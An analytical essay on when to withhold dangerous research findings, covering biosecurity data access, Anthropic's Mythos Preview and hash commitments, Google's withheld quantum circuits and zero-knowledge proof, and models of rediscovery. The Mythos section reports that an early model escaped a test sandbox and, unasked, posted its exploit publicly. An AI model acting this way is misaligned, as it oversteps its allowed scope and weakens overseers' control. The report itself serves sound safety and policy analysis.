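According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the data and code in tiers by how hazardous they are. Applicants say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. *Science* accepted the arrangement, which Microsoft believes is a first for a leading journal.

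Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said on the podcast that the requirements shouldn't be too hard to meet. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and a link to a recognisable institution, or a good explanation of why they lack one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it turned them down and lets them respond. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to fund the scheme permanently.

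This arrangement fills several gaps that Relman, Osterholm and Imperiale identified when a journal withheld the botulinum sequence in 2013. IBBIS has an application process and a permanent budget. It can release material when the risk falls, and if it closes, another trusted organisation is supposed to take over.

The team decided what to withhold by asking whether publishing each item would make harm easier than public tools already made it. This test let them publish more than they would have if they had relied on a general worry about dangerous information. It would also work for other capability findings, though an author needs to know what attackers can already do.

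#### Why this worked when the 2012 plan did not

US officials in the H5N1 case had only about four months and faced export controls and foreign freedom-of-information laws. Microsoft's team had far more time and gave the material to a private body, which freedom-of-information laws usually don't cover. The team also wanted the scheme and could pay for it, whereas the H5N1 authors were responding to a request that at least one of them thought was wrong.

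The people who needed to act on the Microsoft team's finding also had less need of the withheld details than their counterparts in the H5N1 case. In 2012, laboratories watching for dangerous flu strains wanted to know the mutations at once. DNA companies had received improved screening software before Microsoft's team published, so a researcher could wait for a committee without leaving the known weakness open.

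The arrangement does not solve every problem that officials faced. Microsoft does not explain how it deals with export controls, or who would be liable if an approved user leaked the data. The holder may also find it hard to enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a user in another country.

The main drawback was the delay. Wittmann said the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two and the team had written the first paper within a month. They then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how. Wittmann and Alexanian hope other teams can now move faster by copying the arrangement, and IBBIS is already discussing similar schemes with other researchers. A group without Microsoft's money would still have to persuade someone to store its data and review applications for years.

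### Limits on what a model learns

Researchers can also restrict what an AI model is trained on. In 2025 a team posted a preprint on new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, whose genomes they had designed with models from the Evo family, which are trained on DNA. The models' developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. They wanted to let researchers design useful viruses without helping anyone design one that could start an epidemic.

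A limit like this makes it safer to publish the method, because a reader who follows it gets a model with little information about the most dangerous viruses. But it doesn't remove the risk, and *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports concerns that someone could use similar approaches to design small viruses with pandemic potential.

Outsiders can check this restriction more easily than most. Evo 2's weights are public, so researchers can measure how badly the model predicts the viruses that its developers left out of its training data. But public weights also make the restriction easier to reverse. Researchers later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, which improved its predictions of them. The restriction also means that people who study human viruses for good reasons start with a weaker model.

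Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose vetting the users of such tools and giving them different levels of access. They argue that this would also make it possible to oversee how people use the tools. Managed access would preserve more of a tool's value for vetted researchers than cutting its training data would, but only if the developer kept the weights private.

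### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Instead, the company gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, through Project Glasswing, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). The programme was meant to let defenders fix important software before similar models became widely available.

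Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also withheld the details of nearly every flaw the model had found, because over 99% had no fix yet. It described a few patched flaws in full, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. For an unpatched flaw in software that runs virtual machines, it explained the kind of mistake and what it allowed, but did not name the product.

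This was coordinated disclosure. Anthropic promised to publish the documents on each flaw mentioned in its post within 135 days of reporting that flaw. Unlike the H5N1 redaction, the withholding had a deadline from the start.

Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic offered the programme's partners up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source software groups. Defenders outside the programme had to use weaker models. Carlini and colleagues advised them to start with those, which could already find many serious flaws.

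Anthropic had trouble keeping secrets even though it had planned to. In late March, outside researchers found nearly 3,000 of its unpublished files, including a draft announcement of the model, on the open web because someone had failed to change a default setting. The model was another possible source of leaks. In a safety test, Anthropic's researchers told an early version to try to escape from an isolated computer and contact one of them. It succeeded, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked.

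### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic wanted to show that it had found the flaws it was not describing, so it published a cryptographic commitment to each withheld document mentioned in its post. A commitment lets someone fix a statement now and reveal it later, so that readers can check that it hasn't changed.

Anthropic made its commitments with SHA-3, a standard hash function. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. If *d* is the secret document and H is the hash function, Anthropic publishes only the hash, *c*:

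*c* = H(*d*)

When Anthropic later releases the document *d*, anyone can run it through the hash function H and check that the result is *c*. The hash doesn't reveal the document, because in practice nobody can work backwards from *c* to *d*. Anthropic can't swap in another document, because finding two with the same hash would take about 2<sup>112</sup> attempts for the version of SHA-3 in the April post, far more than any computer could make.

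The secrecy depends on *d* being hard to guess. If the document contained only the name of a flawed program, an attacker could hash a list of program names until one matched. A long report with working code is safe from this. The usual solution for a short secret is to add a long random string, *r*, before hashing, so that *c* = H(*r* followed by *d*), and to reveal both *r* and *d* later.

Until Anthropic publishes a document, a commitment to its hash can't show that the flaw is real, that it is serious or that it affects an important program. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the hidden files "could be empty". A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it, could in principle establish some of this before publication.

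Someone could also commit to hundreds of guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. A public list of every commitment makes this harder. Anthropic keeps such a list on its disclosure dashboard, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Withdrawn commitments stay on the list with their hash and date, marked as withdrawn, so outsiders can count the failures.

The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records, and the company says some may be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. Proving when a commitment existed would require a copy of the page that someone outside Anthropic saved at the time.

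A researcher could use the same technique for a preprint by posting a redacted paper with the hash of the full version, then releasing that version when the risk had fallen. This would take almost no effort, need no permission from the server's operators and help settle who made the discovery first. Readers would still have to wait to find out whether the withheld method worked.

### Can outsiders check the claims?

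Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and now leads AI science at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools. She also objected that it had not given the model's false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that are not real. She argued that keeping the model private supported the company's "safety first" image while preventing experts from testing its claims. Even a limited release for independent evaluation would have helped.

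flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, makes a similar complaint about the model's 244-page system card, the document in which Anthropic reported its safety tests. The cybersecurity section contained no count of newly discovered flaws and no list of public identifiers that readers could look up. The claim that there were thousands appeared in the launch announcements instead.

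As evidence, Carlini and colleagues had reported at launch that outside contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The claim of thousands of serious flaws depended on the remaining ratings being as accurate. The researchers admitted that they couldn't be certain of this and that their silence about unpatched flaws made some claims hard to verify. Ajder, another commentator whom the AI Now Institute quotes alongside Khlaaf, thought the claims looked substantial and rejected the charge of "security theatre".

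By November there was much more to check. Anthropic's dashboard covers flaws found by Mythos and its other models:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 |
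| Known to have been fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, which partly answers Khlaaf's question about false positives. But Anthropic hired the firms itself and warns that they may have made mistakes. The confirmed findings also include flaws that someone else had already reported and some that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without this outside check, so the 94.2% doesn't apply to them.

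The 629 fixes are better evidence, because the maintainers had to decide for themselves that their software was flawed. Anthropic considers them more reliable too, although they lag well behind the discoveries. Anyone can now look up published flaws in widely used programs such as Linux and OpenSSL. The charge that Anthropic invented or greatly exaggerated its discoveries is now hard to sustain.

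Khlaaf's request for a comparison with other tools is harder to meet with a list of fixes. Carlini and colleagues mainly compared Mythos with Anthropic's earlier models. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, for example, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while its predecessor produced two in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, including the barrier that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so the exploits were not complete attacks on an ordinary user. The test shows a large improvement over the earlier model, but not how much better Mythos was than the best conventional software.

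A record of real flaws also cannot prove that the model was too dangerous to release, because that depends on what attackers would have done with it and how quickly defenders would have responded. Anthropic made that judgement itself. Digital Watch points out that the company also found the flaws, managed their disclosure and controlled access to the model. Anthropic had briefed US officials before the launch, but no law required it to, and no independent technical authority had tested the model in advance.

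Organisations with early access could test it, but Anthropic had chosen them and was giving them free use of an expensive product. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers could report bad results without fear of losing it. The proposal was meant for staged releases like GPT-2's, but it would suit Project Glasswing equally well.

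Anthropic probably gained publicity from withholding Mythos, and defenders also gained time to fix real flaws, so the motive is a poor guide to whether the decision was right. The restriction was also fairly short. Two months later, Anthropic publicly released Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. Outsiders could then test a closely related model, although safeguards that block dangerous requests can also block the tests needed to check the original claims.

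## How long does a withheld method stay secret?

The clearest evidence comes from Google's quantum computing group, Google Quantum AI. On 31 March 2026 it announced that a future quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the internet's traffic, with far fewer computing resources than earlier methods needed. The group published the resources the attack would require but withheld the method. A researcher in France published an equivalent method 62 days later.

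A researcher at Google found this method, and it concerns quantum computers, so it was not an AI finding. But the team redacted its own paper and posted it as a preprint, as an AI laboratory would have to do to announce a dangerous result safely. No journal editor could ask for more detail or less. The secret was also an idea that a specialist could work out at a desk, without a rare sample like the botulinum bacterium.

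### What Google published and what it withheld

Craig Gidney, a member of the group, had found the improvement around mid-2025. Gidney (2026) recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he meant to publish it, as he had with similar work, but this time he met objections. Babbush and Neven (2026) announced the result for Google in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* and said the team had also "engaged with the U.S. government".

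An elliptic-curve private key is a secret whole number, *k*. The matching public key is a point, *Q*, on a curve, which the owner finds by adding a fixed point *P* to itself *k* times. An ordinary computer can do this quickly but has no practical way to work back from *Q* to *k*. A large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, but nobody has built one that large yet. *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* (Chua, 2026) reports that Google's best processor has 105 physical qubits, the basic components of a quantum computer.

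The difficulty of running the attack depends mainly on how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates it needs. Each logical qubit combines many physical qubits to correct errors. Toffoli gates are basic operations that are resource-intensive on quantum hardware and largely determine how long the attack takes. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 and 70 million. The best earlier attack with a comparable number of gates needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many logical qubits.

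The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the attack, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. If the machine did half the computation in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief could sometimes intercept a transaction before it was recorded.

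Babbush and colleagues wanted people to know these numbers because anyone who overestimated the resources an attack would need might put off switching to post-quantum cryptography, which quantum computers are not expected to break. But they feared that the circuits, the exact sequences of operations, would show attackers how to carry one out. They also worried that an unsupported claim could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, whose value depends partly on trust. They therefore withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had them.

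### How the zero-knowledge proof worked

In *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the security firm Trail of Bits explains zero-knowledge proofs using a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone runs the program and publishes the total, 5, with a proof. A reader can check that the program ran correctly and gave 5, but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

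In Google's proof, the secret was a circuit that adds two points on the curve used by Bitcoin. Shor's algorithm spends most of its time on this step. The team wrote an ordinary program to test the circuit, which worked as follows:

1. The program took in the secret circuit and published its hash, a commitment like those Anthropic later used for unpatched software flaws.
2. It used the circuit itself to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs. Any change to the circuit would change the tests, so Google could not pick easy ones first and design a circuit to pass them.
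3. It simulated the circuit on every input and stopped with an error if any answer was wrong. An ordinary computer can do this because the circuit uses only a limited set of quantum operations.
4. It counted the circuit's qubits and gates and checked that they were within the limits Google had stated.
5. Special software, called a zero-knowledge virtual machine, recorded every step of the run and turned the record into a short proof that anyone could check.

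If the circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all the tests would be at most

(1 − 0.01)<sup>9024</sup> ≈ 2<sup>−130</sup>

which is too small to matter. The proof therefore showed that the circuit was right at least 99% of the time. Shor's algorithm can tolerate a few errors, so the circuit did not have to be perfect.

Readers could then work out the cost of the whole attack from published techniques. It takes 28 point additions, and each needs an extra 3 × 2<sup>16</sup> gates to look up values prepared in advance. For the version with fewer qubits, the proof allowed up to 2.7 million gates per addition:

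28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million

This is within the 90 million that Google announced.

The cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software pointed out in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* that the proof did not cover the rest of the attack. Readers had to accept a separate argument about how errors build up over 28 additions. If each addition failed 1% of the time, the whole attack could fail up to 28% of the time, although an attacker could run it again. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits also assumed that engineers could keep error rates low on a machine thousands of times larger than any Google had built.

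Symbolic Software was uneasy about basing security policy on evidence that outsiders could not fully examine, but it took the redacted paper as a warning. It advised all its clients to use post-quantum cryptography in new systems, because acting too late would be much worse than acting too early.

### The forged proof

Readers also had to trust the testing program, which turned out to have serious bugs. In mid-April, Trail of Bits published a forged proof that appeared to beat both of Google's circuits, and Google's checking software accepted it.

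The forgery relied on two bugs. The program did not check that each instruction had a valid code, and certain invalid codes made it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also let a circuit use the same qubit as both the input and the output of an operation, which reset the qubit to zero. A real quantum circuit can't erase information this way, because its operations must be reversible. The forger could therefore design an ordinary circuit and pass it off as a quantum one.

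In its forged proof, Trail of Bits claimed a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The actual circuit used about six million and could not have run on a quantum computer. An expert would have dismissed a claim of zero gates, but the same bug could have supported any number, and a dishonest team would have chosen a believable one.

Google had fixed the bugs by the time Trail of Bits published the forgery. Babbush and colleagues released a revised paper on 15 April, with new proofs for the same circuits. Their original claim was true, but for two weeks the proof was weaker evidence than it seemed. Trail of Bits noted that it found the bugs only because Google had published the testing program with good documentation. It concluded that a zero-knowledge proof still requires trust, but in software and cryptography rather than in scientific experts.

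The firm also compared Google's approach with coordinated disclosure. In software security, researchers usually publish the details of a flaw about 30 days after a fix becomes available, which helps other defenders learn from it. Google's announcement gave no date for releasing the circuits.

### The open circuits

On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, posted a preprint with a full design and working code. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, reported slightly more qubits than Google and about a tenth fewer gates:

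| Circuit for one point addition | Google's qubits | Google's Toffoli gates | Schrottenloher's qubits | Schrottenloher's Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version with fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Version with fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

The whole attack would therefore take about 72 million gates in the first version and 58 million in the second, compared with 81 million and 64 million for Google. Schrottenloher tested the circuits on 10,000 random inputs and found an error rate comparable to Google's. He did not discuss Google's reasons for secrecy in detail, and said only that he was following the usual practice of making results fully reproducible.

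The main idea is a way to save qubits during division, the most resource-intensive part of adding two points. The usual method is an extended version of Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly reduces one pair of numbers and makes matching changes to a second pair. A quantum circuit must be able to run backwards, so it also has to store a record of its steps. Both pairs and the record take up qubits. Schrottenloher's circuit first works only on the first pair and records its choices as a string of bits. It then replays those choices on the second pair, which takes up no qubits until then.

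He credited this idea to an earlier paper, which Gidney identifies as the Google team's own. That paper was about a different quantum algorithm, but both algorithms need efficient multiplication. Google's announcement had also described the overall structure of its attack, because the team thought every recent paper used something similar. The team withheld only one component, and had already published the idea behind it.

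Others soon went further in an open contest described in *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 people and their AI agents tried to minimise the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates. By 26 July they had cut this score to 1.50 billion, half of Google's 2.99 billion. The contest set a slightly easier problem, in which one of the two points was known in advance. A version adapted to the full attack used 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, for a score still about a third below Google's. Long and colleagues caution that the circuits are not strictly comparable, and they had not assembled or tested a complete attack.

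AI agents did much of the detailed work in the contest, while people supplied research ideas and set goals. Most of the 400 accepted changes that the team classified were small savings, such as removing operations that had no effect on the result. One of the largest gains came from the record-and-replay idea that Schrottenloher had already published. The contest is therefore better evidence of how quickly a crowd can improve a method once it is public than of how quickly the crowd would have found it alone.

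Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both the Google paper and the contest paper. According to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization*, he called Google's withholding "academic censorship with ZK" (zero-knowledge proofs).

### Why the secret ended so soon

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher on the day the preprint appeared and explained why he had not expected the secret to last the year. The first reason was that anyone who read the earlier paper alongside the announcement could connect the two. The team knew this when they chose to withhold the circuits.

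He also argued that knowing a solution exists helps people find it. His example was George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Anthropic's model had lacked that confidence when it first attacked AES. Other people saw this problem with Google's approach before June. Chua quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as doubting that the secrecy would help much once other groups knew that a smaller circuit existed. Within days of the announcement, a researcher on a post-quantum cryptography mailing list wrote that the numbers were "not so surprising" and that Google had probably used optimisations like those in earlier work (*Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, 2026).

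Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney's next reason was that publicity about a secret could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by 100. The contest began as a direct result of Google's paper. But Schrottenloher was already a leading specialist, so the secret could end without publicity bringing in outsiders. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that he and two colleagues had recently designed a version of the attack with very few qubits and far more gates.

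The last problem was pressure on the people who hold the secret. Publishing a zero-knowledge proof hides the method but reveals who has it. Gidney pointed out that if powerful quantum computers already existed, it would be foolish to announce that you alone knew how to carry out attacks with far fewer resources. Nobody is known to have threatened the Google team, but an AI company that advertised a secret attack on software in use today would face the same risk.

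It is hard to tell how much each of these factors contributed. Ivezic dates the earlier Google paper to October 2025, so the clue had been public for about five months before the announcement without anyone publishing the attack. The attack appeared two months after the announcement. This suggests the announcement mattered, although Schrottenloher might have been working on the problem anyway.

Gidney concluded that researchers "should just publish openly". A team at the start-up Oratomic had done so on the same day as Google's announcement, posting *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) on arXiv. The team worked on a different part of the problem, using more efficient error correction to reduce the number of physical qubits needed for each logical one. Chua reports that their smallest machine would take three years to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve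 key, while one with 26,000 qubits would take ten days.

Outside experts could question parts of the Oratomic design because the team had described it. Maria Violaris, a physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits, judged that the smaller machine relied mostly on techniques laboratories had demonstrated separately, and the faster one on more speculative advances. Nobody could examine Google's circuits in this way until Schrottenloher published his own. Withholding the circuits also did not stop another team from publishing an advance towards the same attack on the same day.

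### A simple model of rediscovery

Suppose that *k* groups are working on a problem and that each would expect to solve it in *m* months. If they work independently, and each group's chance of success stays the same from month to month, each has a success rate of 1/*m* per month. The rates add up to *k*/*m*, so the expected wait for the first success is

*m* ÷ *k* months

The chance that the secret lasts at least *t* months is e<sup>−*kt*/*m*</sup>. If each group would take 24 months on average, the results are:

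| Number of groups | Expected wait | Chance of lasting 6 months | Chance of lasting 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 4.8 months | 29% | 8% |
| 20 | 1.2 months | 0.7% | Less than 0.01% |

An announcement can draw more groups to the problem, and each group can work faster once it knows a solution exists. If an announcement raised the number of groups from five to 20 and halved the time each one needed, the expected wait would fall from 4.8 months to about 18 days.

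We can't determine the average wait for similar secrets from the Google case. Under this model, a single wait of two months is compatible with an average anywhere from about two weeks to more than six years, at the 95% confidence level.

The model also measures the time until any group finds the method, but security depends on when an attacker gets it. Suppose one of the five groups is hostile and keeps its discoveries secret. The attacker will have the method after an average of 4.8 months if the other four publish what they find, but after 24 months if they also withhold it and the attacker has to find it alone. A shared agreement to withhold could therefore gain much more time than one team acting alone. Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to follow Google's example, but a single researcher with a different view ended the secrecy.

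Google's secret lasted at most 62 days after the announcement. It may have ended sooner, because an attacker who found the method first would probably not have disclosed it.

#### When AI models find the same thing

Groups are not independent if they read the same clue, or if their AI models become able to solve a problem at about the same time. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. The hypothesis had stood for about 25 years.

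OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, according to The New York Times's *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that its model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. If Anthropic had kept the algorithm secret, the secret would have lasted ten days, until OpenAI's release. Once a proof was public, other researchers posted simpler ones within days, as Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

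The dates don't show exactly how far apart the two discoveries were, because OpenAI may have had its result for some time. But if each company had faced an independent wait averaging 24 months, the chance of the second discovery coming within a month of the first would have been only about 4%. More likely, both companies' models had recently become capable of solving the problem. The same two companies also separately found the weaknesses in internet cryptography that they announced in December, which fits this explanation.

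Two cases are not enough to show that rediscovery is usually this fast. People notice when two companies find the same thing, but a result that only one company finds and keeps secret leaves no public trace. Still, a laboratory that withholds something its newest model found easily should expect its closest competitors to find it soon. It may have longer if the discovery depended on an unusual idea from one of its researchers.

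### Can defenders use the time?

A delay prevents harm only if defenders use it to protect people. If that takes them *d* months, their chance of finishing before anyone rediscovers the method is e<sup>−*kd*/*m*</sup> under the model. With an expected wait for rediscovery of 4.8 months, the chance is 81% if the work takes one month and about 40% if it takes 135 days, the limit Anthropic set for publishing its documents on software flaws. If the work takes three years, the chance is less than 0.1%.

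Software flaws often suit this kind of delay. In one small example, Google fixed the bugs in its testing program within about two weeks, and the details then became public. But somebody has to write a patch, and it protects only people who install it. In early November, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known fix. Each extra month of secrecy about those flaws helped only if the maintainers were working on one.

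Elliptic-curve cryptography also has a remedy, but it will take years to introduce. Google has set a 2029 deadline for switching to post-quantum cryptography. Blockchains may take longer because their users have to agree on the change, and the new signatures are larger and take more computation to process. Some bitcoins can't be moved to safety because their owners have lost the keys. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million dormant bitcoins could be vulnerable.

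Google's two months of secrecy therefore covered only a small part of the time defenders needed. Attackers also lost very little by it, because they had no machine that could run the circuits. The secrecy would have been useful only if it had lasted until such a machine existed. The published resource estimate helped defenders more, because it showed how urgent the switch was.

Knowledge about dangerous viruses can be harder to counter than either of these. Nobody can patch the human immune system against every virus a laboratory might build. The vaccine and drug research that Keim hoped to give a head start can take years, and people in many countries would need the results. As long as people lack immunity, the methods for rebuilding horsepox will remain useful to anyone trying to make a related virus. Withholding such a method for a year would spare the world a year of extra risk, which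 could matter a great deal if the risk is a pandemic, but the danger would return once the method was known. This is a good reason to rely less on keeping results secret and more on deciding whether to do the experiment at all, as US funders now try to do.

Biological weaknesses can sometimes be patched, though. Microsoft's team found a software flaw in DNA screening that quickly got a first fix, and an existing antitoxin worked against the new botulinum toxin. Legal limits on who could obtain the bacterium probably also kept *k* low.

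### When publication helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe weigh how far publication helps people cause harm against how far it helps others prevent it. They identify five factors that affect this balance, and the answers differ a great deal between cases:

| Question | Flaw in widely used software | Google's quantum attack | H5N1 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because others search the same code | Yes, after two months at most | Flu specialists probably could, but less expert people might not |
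| Could they use it? | Often immediately | Only with a much larger quantum computer | Only with a laboratory and considerable skill |
| Would publication lead more people to work on a defence? | Yes, if the maintainers have been slow | The cost estimate mattered more than the circuits | Possibly, though experts disagreed about how useful the mutations would be |
| Is there an effective remedy? | Usually | Yes, except for abandoned coins | Only partly, through vaccines, drugs and surveillance |
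| Can it reach the people who need it? | Within weeks or months, if they install updates | Over several years | Slowly and unevenly |

The first two questions concern how much attackers gain, and the other three how much defenders gain. Publishing is easiest to justify when attackers would soon have the knowledge anyway and defenders can act on it quickly, and hardest when few attackers could discover the method, many could follow it, and nobody has a remedy. The same finding can fit both cases, because a well-equipped government may not need the published method while a small criminal group does.

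Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against simply adopting the software industry's preference for disclosure. That preference makes sense partly because a company can write one patch and send it to millions of computers. Many harmful uses of AI target people or institutions. If researchers publish a better way to generate convincing fraudulent messages, there may be no equivalent patch to protect the people who receive them.

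AI findings about software and cryptography are closer to the cases the industry developed its rules for, but even they vary. Anthropic published its attack on HAWK before anyone relied on the scheme, so HAWK's designers could respond without having to replace it in millions of devices. A practical attack on a cipher already in millions of devices would give defenders much more to do, and attackers could use it as soon as they learned how it worked.

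## Who can review a finding when no journal or funder does?

When several groups hold the same dangerous finding, it becomes public as soon as any one of them posts it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread. That scientist means well, but if enough well-meaning people face the same decision separately, one of them will probably get it wrong.

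### How the risk grows with the number of groups

Suppose that publishing a finding would do more harm than good, that *n* groups have it, and that each has a chance *p* of wrongly deciding to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 20 groups and a 5% chance of error each, this comes to

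1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

If 20 groups each decide whether to withhold a finding, and each is right 95% of the time, one of them will probably still release it. The chance is 23% with five groups and 92% with 50. To bring the risk for 20 groups down to 5%, each would have to cut its error rate from 5% to about 0.26%.

Real groups are not fully independent, because they read the same papers and may make the same mistakes. If all 20 reached the same verdict every time, the chance of publication would be 5%. The true figure probably lies between 5% and 64%.

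Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that groups talk before anyone acts, or that each defers to their collective judgement. If three reviewers decide by majority vote, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly favouring publication, the chance that they wrongly approve it is about 0.7%. But a group with a secret finding often doesn't know who else has it, so it doesn't know whom to consult.

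Giving every reviewer a veto would block too many harmless papers. If 20 reviewers each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless paper, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them blocked it.

A researcher who acts alone may also be right. Gidney, for example, congratulated Schrottenloher on ending the secrecy around Google's quantum circuits. The unilateralist's curse is still a reason to get a second opinion, and three 2026 releases of AI-found cryptanalysis (work on breaking codes) show who gave such opinions.

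### July: an attack on a scheme nobody used

Anthropic's attack on the signature scheme HAWK was easy to share with outsiders because HAWK was a candidate in a public competition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the competition and invites experts to attack the entries before anyone relies on them. HAWK had survived two rounds of this scrutiny over two years. Its designers already knew about the attack when Anthropic announced it on NIST's public mailing list and released the paper on 28 July.

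The attack on AES, released the same day, was even less dangerous. AES-128 encrypts a message in ten rounds, and the attack works only on a seven-round version. It also requires the attacker to obtain the encrypted forms of 2<sup>105</sup> messages they choose, which is impossible in practice.

The AES result was much harder to check than the HAWK result because nobody can run the AES attack, while the HAWK demonstration code can be run by anyone to see whether it works. Anthropic's researchers were not cryptographers, and the company asked academics whether both findings were valid.

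Anthropic held back some other results because it had not finished studying them. One was a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The attack could recover a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. The company planned to publish the details later. It also asked what researchers should do if a model broke a system already in use, and said academia, government and industry would all need to help answer that question.

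### August: a claim that went straight to readers

A researcher who posts a result directly can get a quick review from the whole field. Daniel Simon, of Amazon Web Services' cryptography group, posted a preprint claiming a fast quantum algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem. The Quantum Insider's *Amazon Researcher Claims Quantum Algorithm Could Challenge PQC Foundations* reports that earlier work had linked this problem to several hard problems about lattices, regular arrangements of points that underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. A correct algorithm would have been a serious warning, though not an immediate attack on systems in use.

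By 15 August three other researchers had shown that Simon's algorithm could not work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). They proved a limit on the algorithm itself, so correcting Simon's analysis could not make it work.

Public review did no damage here because the claim was false. If it had been true and the attack practical, the experts checking it would have received the method at the same time as everyone else. Authors who want to avoid that risk need someone who can review their work privately.

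### November: the Cryptography Incident Review Group

On 16 November, Anthropic showed results on lattice cryptography to several outside cryptographers who belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group became publicly known at the end of that month. Anthropic published the results on GitHub on 30 November, and the group released its first statement, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the same day.

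The most prominent result was a quantum attack on certain problems about module lattices, whose repeating algebraic structure makes encryption more efficient. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices of this kind. If *n* measures the size of each structured component and the number of components, *k*, stays fixed, the attack's cost grows roughly as

*n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup>

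This is far slower than exponential growth. In a simplified version where the number of steps is exactly *n*<sup>log₂ *n*</sup>, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises it from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>81</sup>. If the number of steps were 2<sup>*n*</sup>, the same change would raise it from 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>512</sup>. Making the components bigger would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

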